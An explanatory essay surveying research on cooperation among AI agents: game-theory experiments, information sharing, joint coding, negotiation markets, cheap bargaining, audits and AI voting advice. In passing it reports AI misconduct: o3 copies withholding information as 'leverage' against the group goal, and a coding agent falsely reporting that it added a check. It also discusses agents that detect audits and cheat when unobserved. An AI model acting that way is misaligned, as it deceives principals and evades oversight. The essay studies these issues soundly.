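Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these mechanisms. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, rational players can sustain that outcome under mediation or contracting, and also under repetition or Reputation+ if the chance of another round is high enough. In each case, the proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. The result is a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which means that the players would want to carry out the threat. For Reputation−, however, and for the shortened histories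 that the experiments used, the proof gives only an ordinary equilibrium, which may depend on threats nobody would want to carry out.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of the mechanisms, so two companies that expect each other to defect can both keep defecting.

### What the models did

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning switched on and one without. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They gave the actions neutral labels to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game. For mediation and contracting, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

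A score of 0 in the table means the players did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The columns for single games apply this scale to the average payoffs in the paper.

| | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
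| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | – |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

Contracting did best on average, but most of its lead over repetition comes from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The two were close in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game, perhaps because most of the models struggled to write a contract that made trust worthwhile. Repetition did badly in the public goods game, where a player can only punish a free-rider by withholding money from everyone, including the third player who contributed. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before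 they had seen another player defect.

The contracts worked partly because the players needed only one good proposal, and at least one proposed contract or mediator usually won every player's approval. The models then accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen delegated to a mediator less reliably, which explains much of the gap between contracts and mediators.

Reputation did little to reward cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Reputation+, which is better in theory, did worse than the simpler version. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts state how the incentives have changed, whereas models have to interpret a history, and more history may just add clutter. This matters for several proposals in the previous section, which would rely on records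 of how agents have behaved.

Users would probably switch to whichever agents earned them the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of *replicator dynamics*, in which models that earn more than average gain population share. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the erratic defectors' share shrank, the remaining models met more cooperators, and scores rose to almost 1. The researchers could not sensibly run this calculation for reputation.

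This is encouraging, but the calculation only changes the proportions of six existing models. A real market would also attract new agents, some built to find loopholes in other people's contracts. Some agents can also do badly even when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. A user whose agent signed those contracts would have been better off without them, though Claude's results varied a lot between runs and its average rose to 1.15 after selection.

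Tewolde stresses that the study compares particular versions of the mechanisms. The voting procedure may explain some of the success of contracting and mediation, and reputation might do better if the agents shared a norm for judging each other's records. The experiment also enforces every contract automatically and for free, whereas the bakery would find enforcement the hardest part of dealing with a stranger's agent.

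Cooperation that earns a high score can also harm outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers keep their price at $5, which customers would see as collusion.

### Does better reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Older models were often more cooperative than people. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, nearly double the human rate. Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 that suggest cooperation has declined. Li and Shirado observed that models optimised for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games.

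*CoopEval* complicates this, since the recent models without reasoning defected as well. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train nearly all models on text produced by reasoning models, so that even models that answer at once have picked up the habit. The models' instructions may also matter. Defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is the right answer for a player who wants as many points as possible for itself. When a contract changed the right answer, the same models mostly changed their behaviour, still citing their own payoff as the reason. In a repeated public goods game, by contrast, free-riding can ruin an arrangement that would have benefited the free-rider too.

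Changing the social setting can also affect cooperation. Tonini and Galke had three small models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same 3/3, 1/1 and 5/0 payoffs as the car companies. They divided six players into two teams and compared repeated play alone, team rivalry alone, and both together. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when repeated play and team rivalry were combined, even in the first round against an unknown opponent. The third model, Cogito, did not follow this pattern, possibly because it understood the game less well.

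Part of this effect may come from the instructions. In the combined condition, players were prompted to maximise their team's score as well as their own. Two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so there was a good chance that an unknown opponent's points counted towards the player's own goal.

### Unwilling or unable

A contract with a penalty can change an agent's incentives, but it can't help an agent that is trying to cooperate and failing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate unwillingness to cooperate from inability by letting agents cooperate at no loss to themselves.

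The researchers put ten copies of one model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was told to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that asked for everything it needed, sent whatever others asked for and submitted each task immediately completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103.

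Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made every request automatically and the agents only had to answer, so low scores should indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, the system answered every request automatically and the agents only had to ask and submit, so low scores should indicate a lack of skill. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as rounded percentages of the simple program's total.

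| | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. o3 could do the work almost perfectly once it had the information, but its copies withheld information from one another. Its private reasoning supports this reading, since 39% of its recorded thoughts included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the simulation did not involve bargaining.

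The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent requests automatically instead of leaving this to the agents. If the score measured only willingness to cooperate, removing an obstacle shouldn't have lowered it. In normal play, o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests truthfully. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle, or treated them differently from requests that its partners had chosen to send. Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini among the models that fail to cooperate, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for o3.

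Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, when a task was worth $10,000, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the right procedure raised it by 83% without changing anyone's payoff, so some of o3's reluctance may have been a failure to work out what the group's goal required. The same instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models, though eight is too few to rule out a connection.

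Coding gives a more realistic test of ability, because the resulting program either works or doesn't. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other. Afterwards the researchers merge the two versions and test both features.

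Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, around half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. Averaged over all five models, the drop was about 30%. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages reduced clashes over which lines to edit, especially when an agent announced its plan in its first turn, but they did much less to establish what the code was supposed to do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code would use, so the merged program failed.

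Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42% of them, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% were failures to communicate at all. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not verify the report because it could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

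Some of this may be due to the working conditions. The single agent knew both features and could see all the code, and human programmers who share a project can normally see each other's work. Khatua and colleagues recommend similar visibility for agents, for example by having them paste the relevant code into a message so that the partner can check it. Broken promises are still a problem for prosaic cooperation, because a contract lets the other side claim damages when an agent forgets what it agreed to, but doesn't produce the working program.

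### Markets and negotiations

AI agents are likely to meet as strangers in markets, and researchers have begun to build small simulated ones. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. The customers and firms are invented, so researchers can calculate how much each side gains from a trade and test how easily a seller can manipulate a buyer's agent.

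In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a market in which AI agents traded real goods for its employees. Employees told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's agent then posted listings, haggled with the other agents and closed deals in a company chat channel, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the items. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Opus, and in the other two, some agents used Haiku, a weaker model.

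VPN Central's news article *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the 69 participants listed more than 500 items, and their agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, roughly 11–12% of the average price, yet participants with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

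The experiment is weak evidence about hostile markets, because colleagues trading household goods have little reason to cheat each other and all the agents came from one company. But it suggests that people with weaker agents could get worse deals without complaining, since a buyer sees only the price she paid and not the price a better agent would have got. *CoopEval* found a similar gap under contracts, where the best model scored 1.14 on average and GPT-4o only 0.45, though both did better than they would have if everyone had defected.

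Experiments on bargaining give mixed results on how well agents use their position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated a sale in which any price between $225,000 and $235,000 would suit both sides. Describing the buyer or the seller as strong or weak changed the price little. In one set of negotiations, the median price was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. Prices tended to fall at one end of the range or the other, so one side often got nearly all the gain. A person in a strong position who used such an agent might therefore gain nothing from that position.

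Models seem to respond to some market conditions. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers' agents did consistently worse when the seller had a monopoly, as buyers do in real markets. Deals were less common when the buyer already had a bad impression of the seller. They were more common when the buyer could pay in instalments, though this option often raised the price. Most models also reached agreement more often with models from their own series, perhaps because similar training gives them compatible styles. A firm's choice of agent could therefore affect whom it can easily do business with.

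*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is a larger experiment in which one side knows more than the other. The bakery, for instance, knows how much bread it expects to sell, and the mill does not. If the mill makes the first offer, it can design the offer so that the bakery's answer reveals its demand. If the bakery goes first, its own offer may reveal it. The experiment covers 2,160 negotiations by nine models and varies the buyer's demand, who proposes first and how patient each side is. The agents know the numbers they need but have to work out the strategy themselves. They all receive the same style of prompt, and the researchers warn against reading the resulting profit split as a model's natural bargaining bias.

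### Do these games predict anything?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that toy experiments with current models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out most of what makes real situations difficult, but in complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent cooperated or merely reasoned well. Describing a game differently can change a model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The famous games also almost certainly appear in the training data, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

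Tilli also worries that an agent may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal. GPT-4o seems to be an example. Tewolde and colleagues saw it work out that one action was always best and then choose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Someone who looked only at its choices might have called it the most cooperative of the six models. But it was the first to disappear once selection began, so its cooperation would have been a poor guide to how later agents behave.

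The newer models in *CoopEval* are less open to this criticism, because they defect when it benefits them and mostly cooperate when a contract makes that in their interest. The study's neutral labels also reduce the influence of famous examples, though perhaps not by enough. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect is partly because the game is so common in training data.

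Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents one at a time instead of simulating whole situations. Researchers would ask how each property affects interactions between agents and, separately, how far existing agents have it. The properties include whether an agent keeps its commitments even when doing so harms it, whether it can judge who deserves trust, whether it dislikes seeing others do well, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could test each property in many settings, some of which might look less like tests. Whether some of these properties are useful or harmful depends on the agent's other properties. For example, an agent that always keeps its word is a good partner, but if it is also easy to exploit, it may make promises that harm its owner.

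Yadav and colleagues already come close to this approach by measuring willingness and skill separately. But their trouble with o3-mini shows that even a simple property can be hard to isolate. Tilli acknowledges that researchers may have to redo much of the work if they leave out an important property or define it badly. She would therefore keep the simulations as a check. Researchers would predict a group's behavior from its agents' measured properties, then run the game to see whether the prediction was right.

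## What changes when bargaining and oversight become cheap?

In the contract experiments described above, AI agents could write and enforce agreements for free. Elsewhere, agreements cost something, and many that would leave everyone better off never happen. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that people whose activities interfere with each other could often bargain to a good result without a regulator if bargaining was cheap. Medema (2020) states this as a theorem: if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources will end up in efficient use no matter who held the rights at the start. "Efficient" here means that no Pareto improvement remains.

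Suppose a firm earns 900 a month by making deliveries at night on a street with 120 households. The noise costs each household 10, or 1,200 in all, so ending the deliveries would create a surplus of 300. If the law allows the deliveries, the households can offer the firm 8.75 each to stop. The firm receives 1,050 and is 150 better off, and each household gains 1.25. If the law instead gives the households a right to quiet, the firm would have to pay them 1,200 to earn 900, so it doesn't make the deliveries. The street is quiet under either law, and the choice of law affects only whether the households have to pay for it.

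If negotiating takes up 15 worth of each household's time, the total cost is 1,800, six times the surplus, so nobody negotiates and the street is quiet only if the law requires it. If AI agents negotiate for 0.05 per household, the total cost is 6, which leaves 294 of the surplus. The deal is worth making at any cost below 2.50 per household.

Medema adds a condition for every starting point to lead to the same outcome. Roughly, people's wealth must not affect how they value things or limit what they can bid. A poor household might be unable to spare 8.75 to buy quiet, yet refuse to sell a right to quiet at that price if it already had one.

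### The case for cheap agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. People settle quickly partly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In one of the paper's examples, agents start negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research funder ARIA, goes further and says AI is already collapsing these costs.

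An agent also has to know what its principal wants, which is harder for some deals than others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things, and small errors in describing these preferences can add up. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple.

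If agents learn complicated preferences, they could make some old ideas practical. In the *deferred acceptance* algorithm of 1962, job seekers apply to employers in order of preference. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Once the applications stop, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. But the algorithm requires everyone to rank their options, and few people will rank a thousand employers. An agent might produce the ranking from a paragraph about what its user likes.

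Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a delivery truck whose agent looks up the "clean air fee" on each street, which is higher where a child has asthma, and then pays the residents or finds another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero. For deals that might be too small to justify enforcing, he suggests automatic escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed.

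Shahidi and colleagues cite two studies of hiring as evidence that agents can help people in markets. In one, job seekers could do better when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. In the other, software that helped people write their applications raised their chances of being hired. These results from real labour markets are useful, but an interview isn't a negotiation over terms, and neither study tests whether two agents can settle a contract that both principals will still accept a year later.

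### Free-riders and hold-outs

Cheap negotiation would remove the bill of 1,800, but some households could still gain by refusing to pay. Suppose their agents ask everyone for 8.75, and the deal goes ahead once they have raised the firm's 900, which takes 103 households. A household that expects 103 others to pay does best by refusing, because the street will go quiet anyway. If more than 17 households refuse, the deal collapses. A loyal and capable agent may make this worse, because it will notice the chance to gain by refusing even if its principal would have just paid.

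The agents could instead write a contract that takes effect only if all 120 households sign. Nobody can then enjoy the quiet without paying, but every household can demand payment for signing. If the other 119 are willing to pay up to 10 each, they can raise 1,190. The firm needs 900, so the last household could demand up to 290 to sign. If two households each hold out for 200, there is no deal.

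### When only the parties know what a deal is worth

In the example so far, everyone knows that the noise costs each household 10. Usually only the household knows how much the noise costs it, and it may gain by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this can prevent two people from making a deal that would benefit both, even when bargaining is free.

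Their theorem concerns one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are statistically independent, any value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, and they value money and the object separately. If both bargain in their own interest, no procedure can satisfy all of these requirements:

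- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers haggling, auctions and sealed offers. For any bargaining procedure, a broker could ask two people for their values in confidence and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither would gain by lying, because the broker already plays their best strategy when they tell the truth. So if no procedure with honest reports can meet the requirements, no other procedure can either. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

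Suppose the object is a used bicycle, and its value to each party is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the best available procedure, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of her value, and the buyer offers 8.33 plus two-thirds of his. If the bicycle is worth 30 to her and 50 to him, she asks for 45 and he offers 41.67, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 20. They trade only when the bicycle is worth at least 25 more to him than to her.

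This loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gains, since the lost trades are the least valuable ones. An outsider could make the bargaining fully efficient by subsidising it, but in this example the subsidy would have to average at least 16.67 per meeting, which is as much as the trades are worth. To make honesty in each party's interest without losing any good trade, the procedure has to give each of the two parties, on average, the whole gain from trade. The trade provides that gain only once, so the subsidy has to provide it a second time.

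Large groups do much worse. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they value a yes, independently of the others' values. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

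To see why, suppose that quiet is worth either 5 or 15 to each household, with equal probability, so the average is still 10. The scheme is voluntary, so it can't charge a household more than quiet is worth to it. A household with a value of 15 therefore gains by claiming 5, unless that claim might stop the deal. Among 120 households, one claim rarely decides the outcome. If they all claim 5, they raise 600 and the firm keeps its trucks running.

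With these numbers, even the best voluntary scheme that covers its costs on average would end the deliveries less than 1% of the time, although ending them is almost always worthwhile. If there were only ten households and the firm earned 75, the best such scheme would end them about half the time, even though it would be worthwhile in 95% of cases.

American oil fields may be a real example. Several owners can pump from the same field, and they usually waste less if they *unitize* it, or run it as a single operation. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) cites research showing that in 1975, more than a century after petroleum was first discovered in America, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of Texas's were still not completely unitized. People generally agreed that unitization was efficient. But negotiating it was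 also expensive, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the failure came from private information.

### Which conditions could AI change?

Both theorems already assume that negotiation is free, so lowering its cost from 15 to 0.05 does nothing about the problem they describe. AI can help with that problem only by changing one of the theorems' other conditions.

The most promising change is in what the parties know about each other. If agents could establish that the bicycle is worth between 20 and 30 to the seller and between 60 and 70 to the buyer, the ranges would no longer overlap, and a fixed price of 45 would always benefit both. Marx (2024) finds that in a more general model, if the gap between the ranges is large enough, bargaining is efficient regardless of who owns what or who has more bargaining power. But people have good reason to hide their values, because a seller who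 knows that the bicycle is worth 70 to the buyer can ask for 69. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information for this reason, so the benefit depends largely on whether agents can safely disclose just enough to narrow the ranges.

The parties' values might also be related. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) models residents who must all agree before a polluting plant can operate. Each resident's harm is private, but all the harms depend on a common factor that nobody observes, such as how dangerous the pollution is. A mediator can therefore partly predict one resident's report from the others' reports, which weakens that resident's bargaining position. In this model, large groups can reach efficient decisions.

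Lehrer and Neeman reach the opposite conclusion for groups in which neighbours' values are related but those of distant people are nearly independent. They also require the scheme to treat people anonymously, so it can't use information about who lives next to whom. An AI mediator could probably keep track of who neighbours whom among 120 households, which weakens their argument that schemes without anonymity would be too complicated for large groups.

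Pesendorfer's solution might still be hard to accept. The version that maximises the plant's profit pays badly harmed residents only if everyone reports serious harm. This almost never happens in a large group, so the payment has to be enormous to compensate them on average. These residents would probably prefer a smaller payment that they were sure to receive.

Agents could also bargain over several things at once, such as night deliveries, parking and the hours of the firm's car wash. Figueroa's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) examines when such packages allow efficient trade under private information. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption about how people value money. Efficient trade then becomes possible in many cases, as long as private information doesn't affect people's preferences too strongly. So some of the pessimism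 about efficient trade comes from a modelling assumption that may be wrong whether or not AI is involved.

The remaining condition is voluntary participation. Krier's remedy for hold-outs is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines these into one offer. Everyone receives the same price, so he argues that exaggerating can only make the deal fail, but if everyone must agree, the price has to satisfy the most demanding member, who can raise it by asking for more.

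The club can also fail when everyone is honest. Suppose the households have a right to quiet, half of them would give it up for 5 and half for 15, and night deliveries would earn the firm 1,500. The noise would cost the households 1,200 in total, so the deliveries should go ahead. But at a common price of 15, the firm would have to pay 1,800, which is more than it would earn.

Krier's other remedy is a fee based on the price a person claims. At 2% a year, a household that demands 290 would owe 5.80, and one that asks for 10 would owe 0.20. This should discourage bluffing, but a night-shift nurse who really values her quiet at 290 would also have to pay for a right she already had. Because the fee makes refusal expensive, participation is no longer voluntary in the theorems' sense. This fits Lehrer and Neeman's conclusion that in large groups, anonymous bargaining either changes almost nothing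 or violates somebody's rights.

That may be acceptable, and governments already tax and regulate people who never agreed to it. But it makes the choice between bargaining and government less stark than Krier's essay suggests. He accepts that democratic politics must decide who starts with which rights, that courts must enforce the deals, and that the state must forbid some things outright, such as releasing a pathogen.

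### Crowds and gatekeepers

Someone also has to read all the offers that agents make. If an employer spends five minutes on each application, 50 applications take about four hours and 1,000 take 83. Each applicant saves time by having an agent apply everywhere, but the employer may find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that this has already begun. The effort of applying also used to signal interest, since someone who spent an evening on a cover letter probably wanted the job.

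One response is to charge for sending. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may charge for each post, and they describe a Cloudflare feature that lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. A fee restores some of the transaction costs that agents were supposed to remove, but it wastes less because the recipient can spend it, whereas nobody gets back the evening spent on a cover letter. However, a fee is a worse signal than time spent, because the same fee means less to a rich applicant than to a poor one.

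Agents can also crowd each other by making the same choice. Suppose the main road into a town takes 30 minutes, while a side road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every ten cars on it. If 1,000 agents see that the side road is empty and all choose it, the trip takes 110 minutes. The two roads would be equally fast if only 200 took the side road. Better information about current traffic doesn't help, because each agent needs to know what the others are about to do.

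Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, calls such events "digital stampedes" and imagines two million agents trying to buy the same concert tickets at 10 a.m. The article promotes Chopra's own protocol, in which agents pass on early signs of what others plan. Tolls or random assignment would also spread the cars out. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues more broadly for mediation in the design of agents, because designers who each serve their own users can produce bad results together.

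Sellers will adapt as well. Prices for the same product largely failed to converge after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected them to. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to agents by making their prices more confusing. Agents better at matching products to people's tastes could even widen price differences, since a buyer who has found exactly the right product is less likely to leave over the price.

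The savings also depend on whether agents can reach each other. They might meet on an open network like the web, or inside marketplaces that a few companies control. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends them. The borrowed agent may work better on that platform, but it can steer its user towards whatever earns the platform the most. Some platforms already use lawsuits, terms of service and instructions to web crawlers to keep outside agents away. They can legitimately complain that these agents use their data without helping to pay for it, but they may also want to keep out competitors. Shahidi and colleagues leave open who should get access and on what terms. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in those rules.

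A platform could also cancel the savings by charging for access. Negotiating costs the households only 6, but if the platform that hosts the negotiation charges 2.60 per household, the fees total 312, more than the entire surplus. A platform that knew the size of the surplus would charge slightly less and keep almost all of the surplus.

### Careful but rare oversight

Once the households have paid the firm to limit its noise, somebody has to check that it does. The original forum discussion suggested that cheap AI labour could make such checks rarer but more thorough.

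Suppose the firm gains *G* from a secret night delivery, an overseer audits each night with probability *p*, and a firm that is caught pays a penalty *F*. If an audit always finds the truth, cheating costs the firm *pF* on average, so it doesn't pay when

*pF* > *G*.

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 2,000, the overseer has to audit slightly more than 5% of nights. If the penalty can't exceed 400, perhaps because the firm has no more assets for a court to seize, the figure rises to 25%.

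An overseer who audits carelessly must audit more often. If an audit detects cheating with probability *d*, the condition becomes *pdF* > *G*. To deter cheating that would gain 100, the overseer must audit on more than the share of nights shown in the table.

| | Careful audit (always detects cheating) | Quick audit (detects one case in five) |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty of 2,000** | 5% | 25% |
| **Penalty of 400** | 25% | Impossible |

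In the last case, a cheating firm would lose only 80 on average even if it were audited every night, so it would still profit from cheating. Careful audits therefore matter most when penalties are small. These audits have been expensive, but AI could make them cheaper. If a careful audit costs 200, checking 25% of nights adds 50 to the agreement's average nightly cost, compared with 0.50 if an AI system can do the same work for 2.

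Auditing fewer deals also leads to fewer false accusations. If 1% of audits of honest deals end in a false accusation, auditing 5% of 100,000 honest deals produces 50, and auditing 25% produces 250.

Speed is a bigger problem for rare audits. The calculation treats each breach separately, but an AI agent might break an agreement hundreds of times before anyone looks. Suppose the firm has 2,000 in assets and moves the proceeds of cheating out of the court's reach. After 21 breaches it has gained 2,100, which is more than any penalty can take from it, so it profits even if it is certain to be caught. The overseer therefore has to act before the gains exceed what a court can recover. Continuous automated monitoring could make this possible, as could a deposit that grows with the number of deals an agent may make between audits.

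Audit nights also have to be unpredictable. An agent that can tell when it is being checked could behave well on those nights and cheat on the others, and the audits would miss the cheating.

Krier would apply automated auditing to governments too, for instance to monitor public spending and to detect when an industry has captured its regulator. Both governments and households would have to keep paying for audits that rarely find anything. If audits deter the firm completely, the households may stop paying after a year of clean reports, and a firm that expects this can start its night deliveries again. Cheaper audits are easier to keep paying for. The households could also pay for the year's audits in advance and let a public lottery choose the nights, so that they couldn't quietly stop.

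## What could AI change in voting and group deliberation?

The 120 households on the noisy street struggle to make a deal because any of them can refuse. A vote avoids this problem, since its result binds the losing side too. Suppose their town holds a referendum on banning night deliveries. An AI could advise a resident, who then votes herself. It could also vote for her, both in the referendum and on hundreds of smaller questions that the town would otherwise leave to its council.

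People have long taken advice on how to vote, so an AI adviser is prosaic. An AI that casts the vote resembles a proxy, someone who votes in another person's place, as often happens at shareholder meetings. If a voter tells it to vote yes, it does only what a human proxy would do. If it works out her vote from what it knows about her, it acts more like an elected representative with a single constituent, a role that no existing institution quite matches.

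The forum reply listed frequent direct votes as a new form of cooperation. Direct democracy is ancient, but few citizens have time to read every bill. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on every bill according to that citizen's preferences.

### AI as a voting adviser

Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT compared the candidates on issues he chose but would not tell him how to vote.

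Voting advice websites have offered something similar since about the mid-2000s. A voter enters her position on several issues and how much each one matters to her, and the site looks for the closest party. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) uses a typical formula. For each issue, the distance between voter and party on an 11-point scale is multiplied by the importance the voter gives the issue, from 1 to 5. The party with the lowest total across issues fits best. If a party is 1 point away on immigration, which the voter rates 5, and 6 points away on taxes, which she rates 1, its total is 11. A party that agrees with her on taxes but is 3 points away on immigration fits her worse, with a total of 15.

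Atkinson and Saproza told Google's Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 thought about taxes, immigration and climate, and asked it which party each should support. For a slim majority, Gemini picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for just over 10% it picked one further away. People with little education or little interest in politics, who rarely use voting advice websites, gained the most.

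Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. Anyone can inspect the formula, but it is very hard to trace why Gemini's recommendations were skewed this way. The three issues also leave out much of what people vote on, so a "closer" party isn't necessarily a better choice.

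Chatbots also get simpler facts wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could have made someone miss a deadline or a required step. Claude was wrong about one time in three on these questions. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers partly used its programming interface, but the researchers found similar results on the website.

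### What a delegate needs

A voter can check advice before she acts on it, but a delegate acts without her. The town would first have to make sure that each resident gets one vote. Anyone can run a thousand copies of an agent, so the town would need to link each agent reliably to its owner. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists votes from fake identities among the dangers of letting agents take part in governance.

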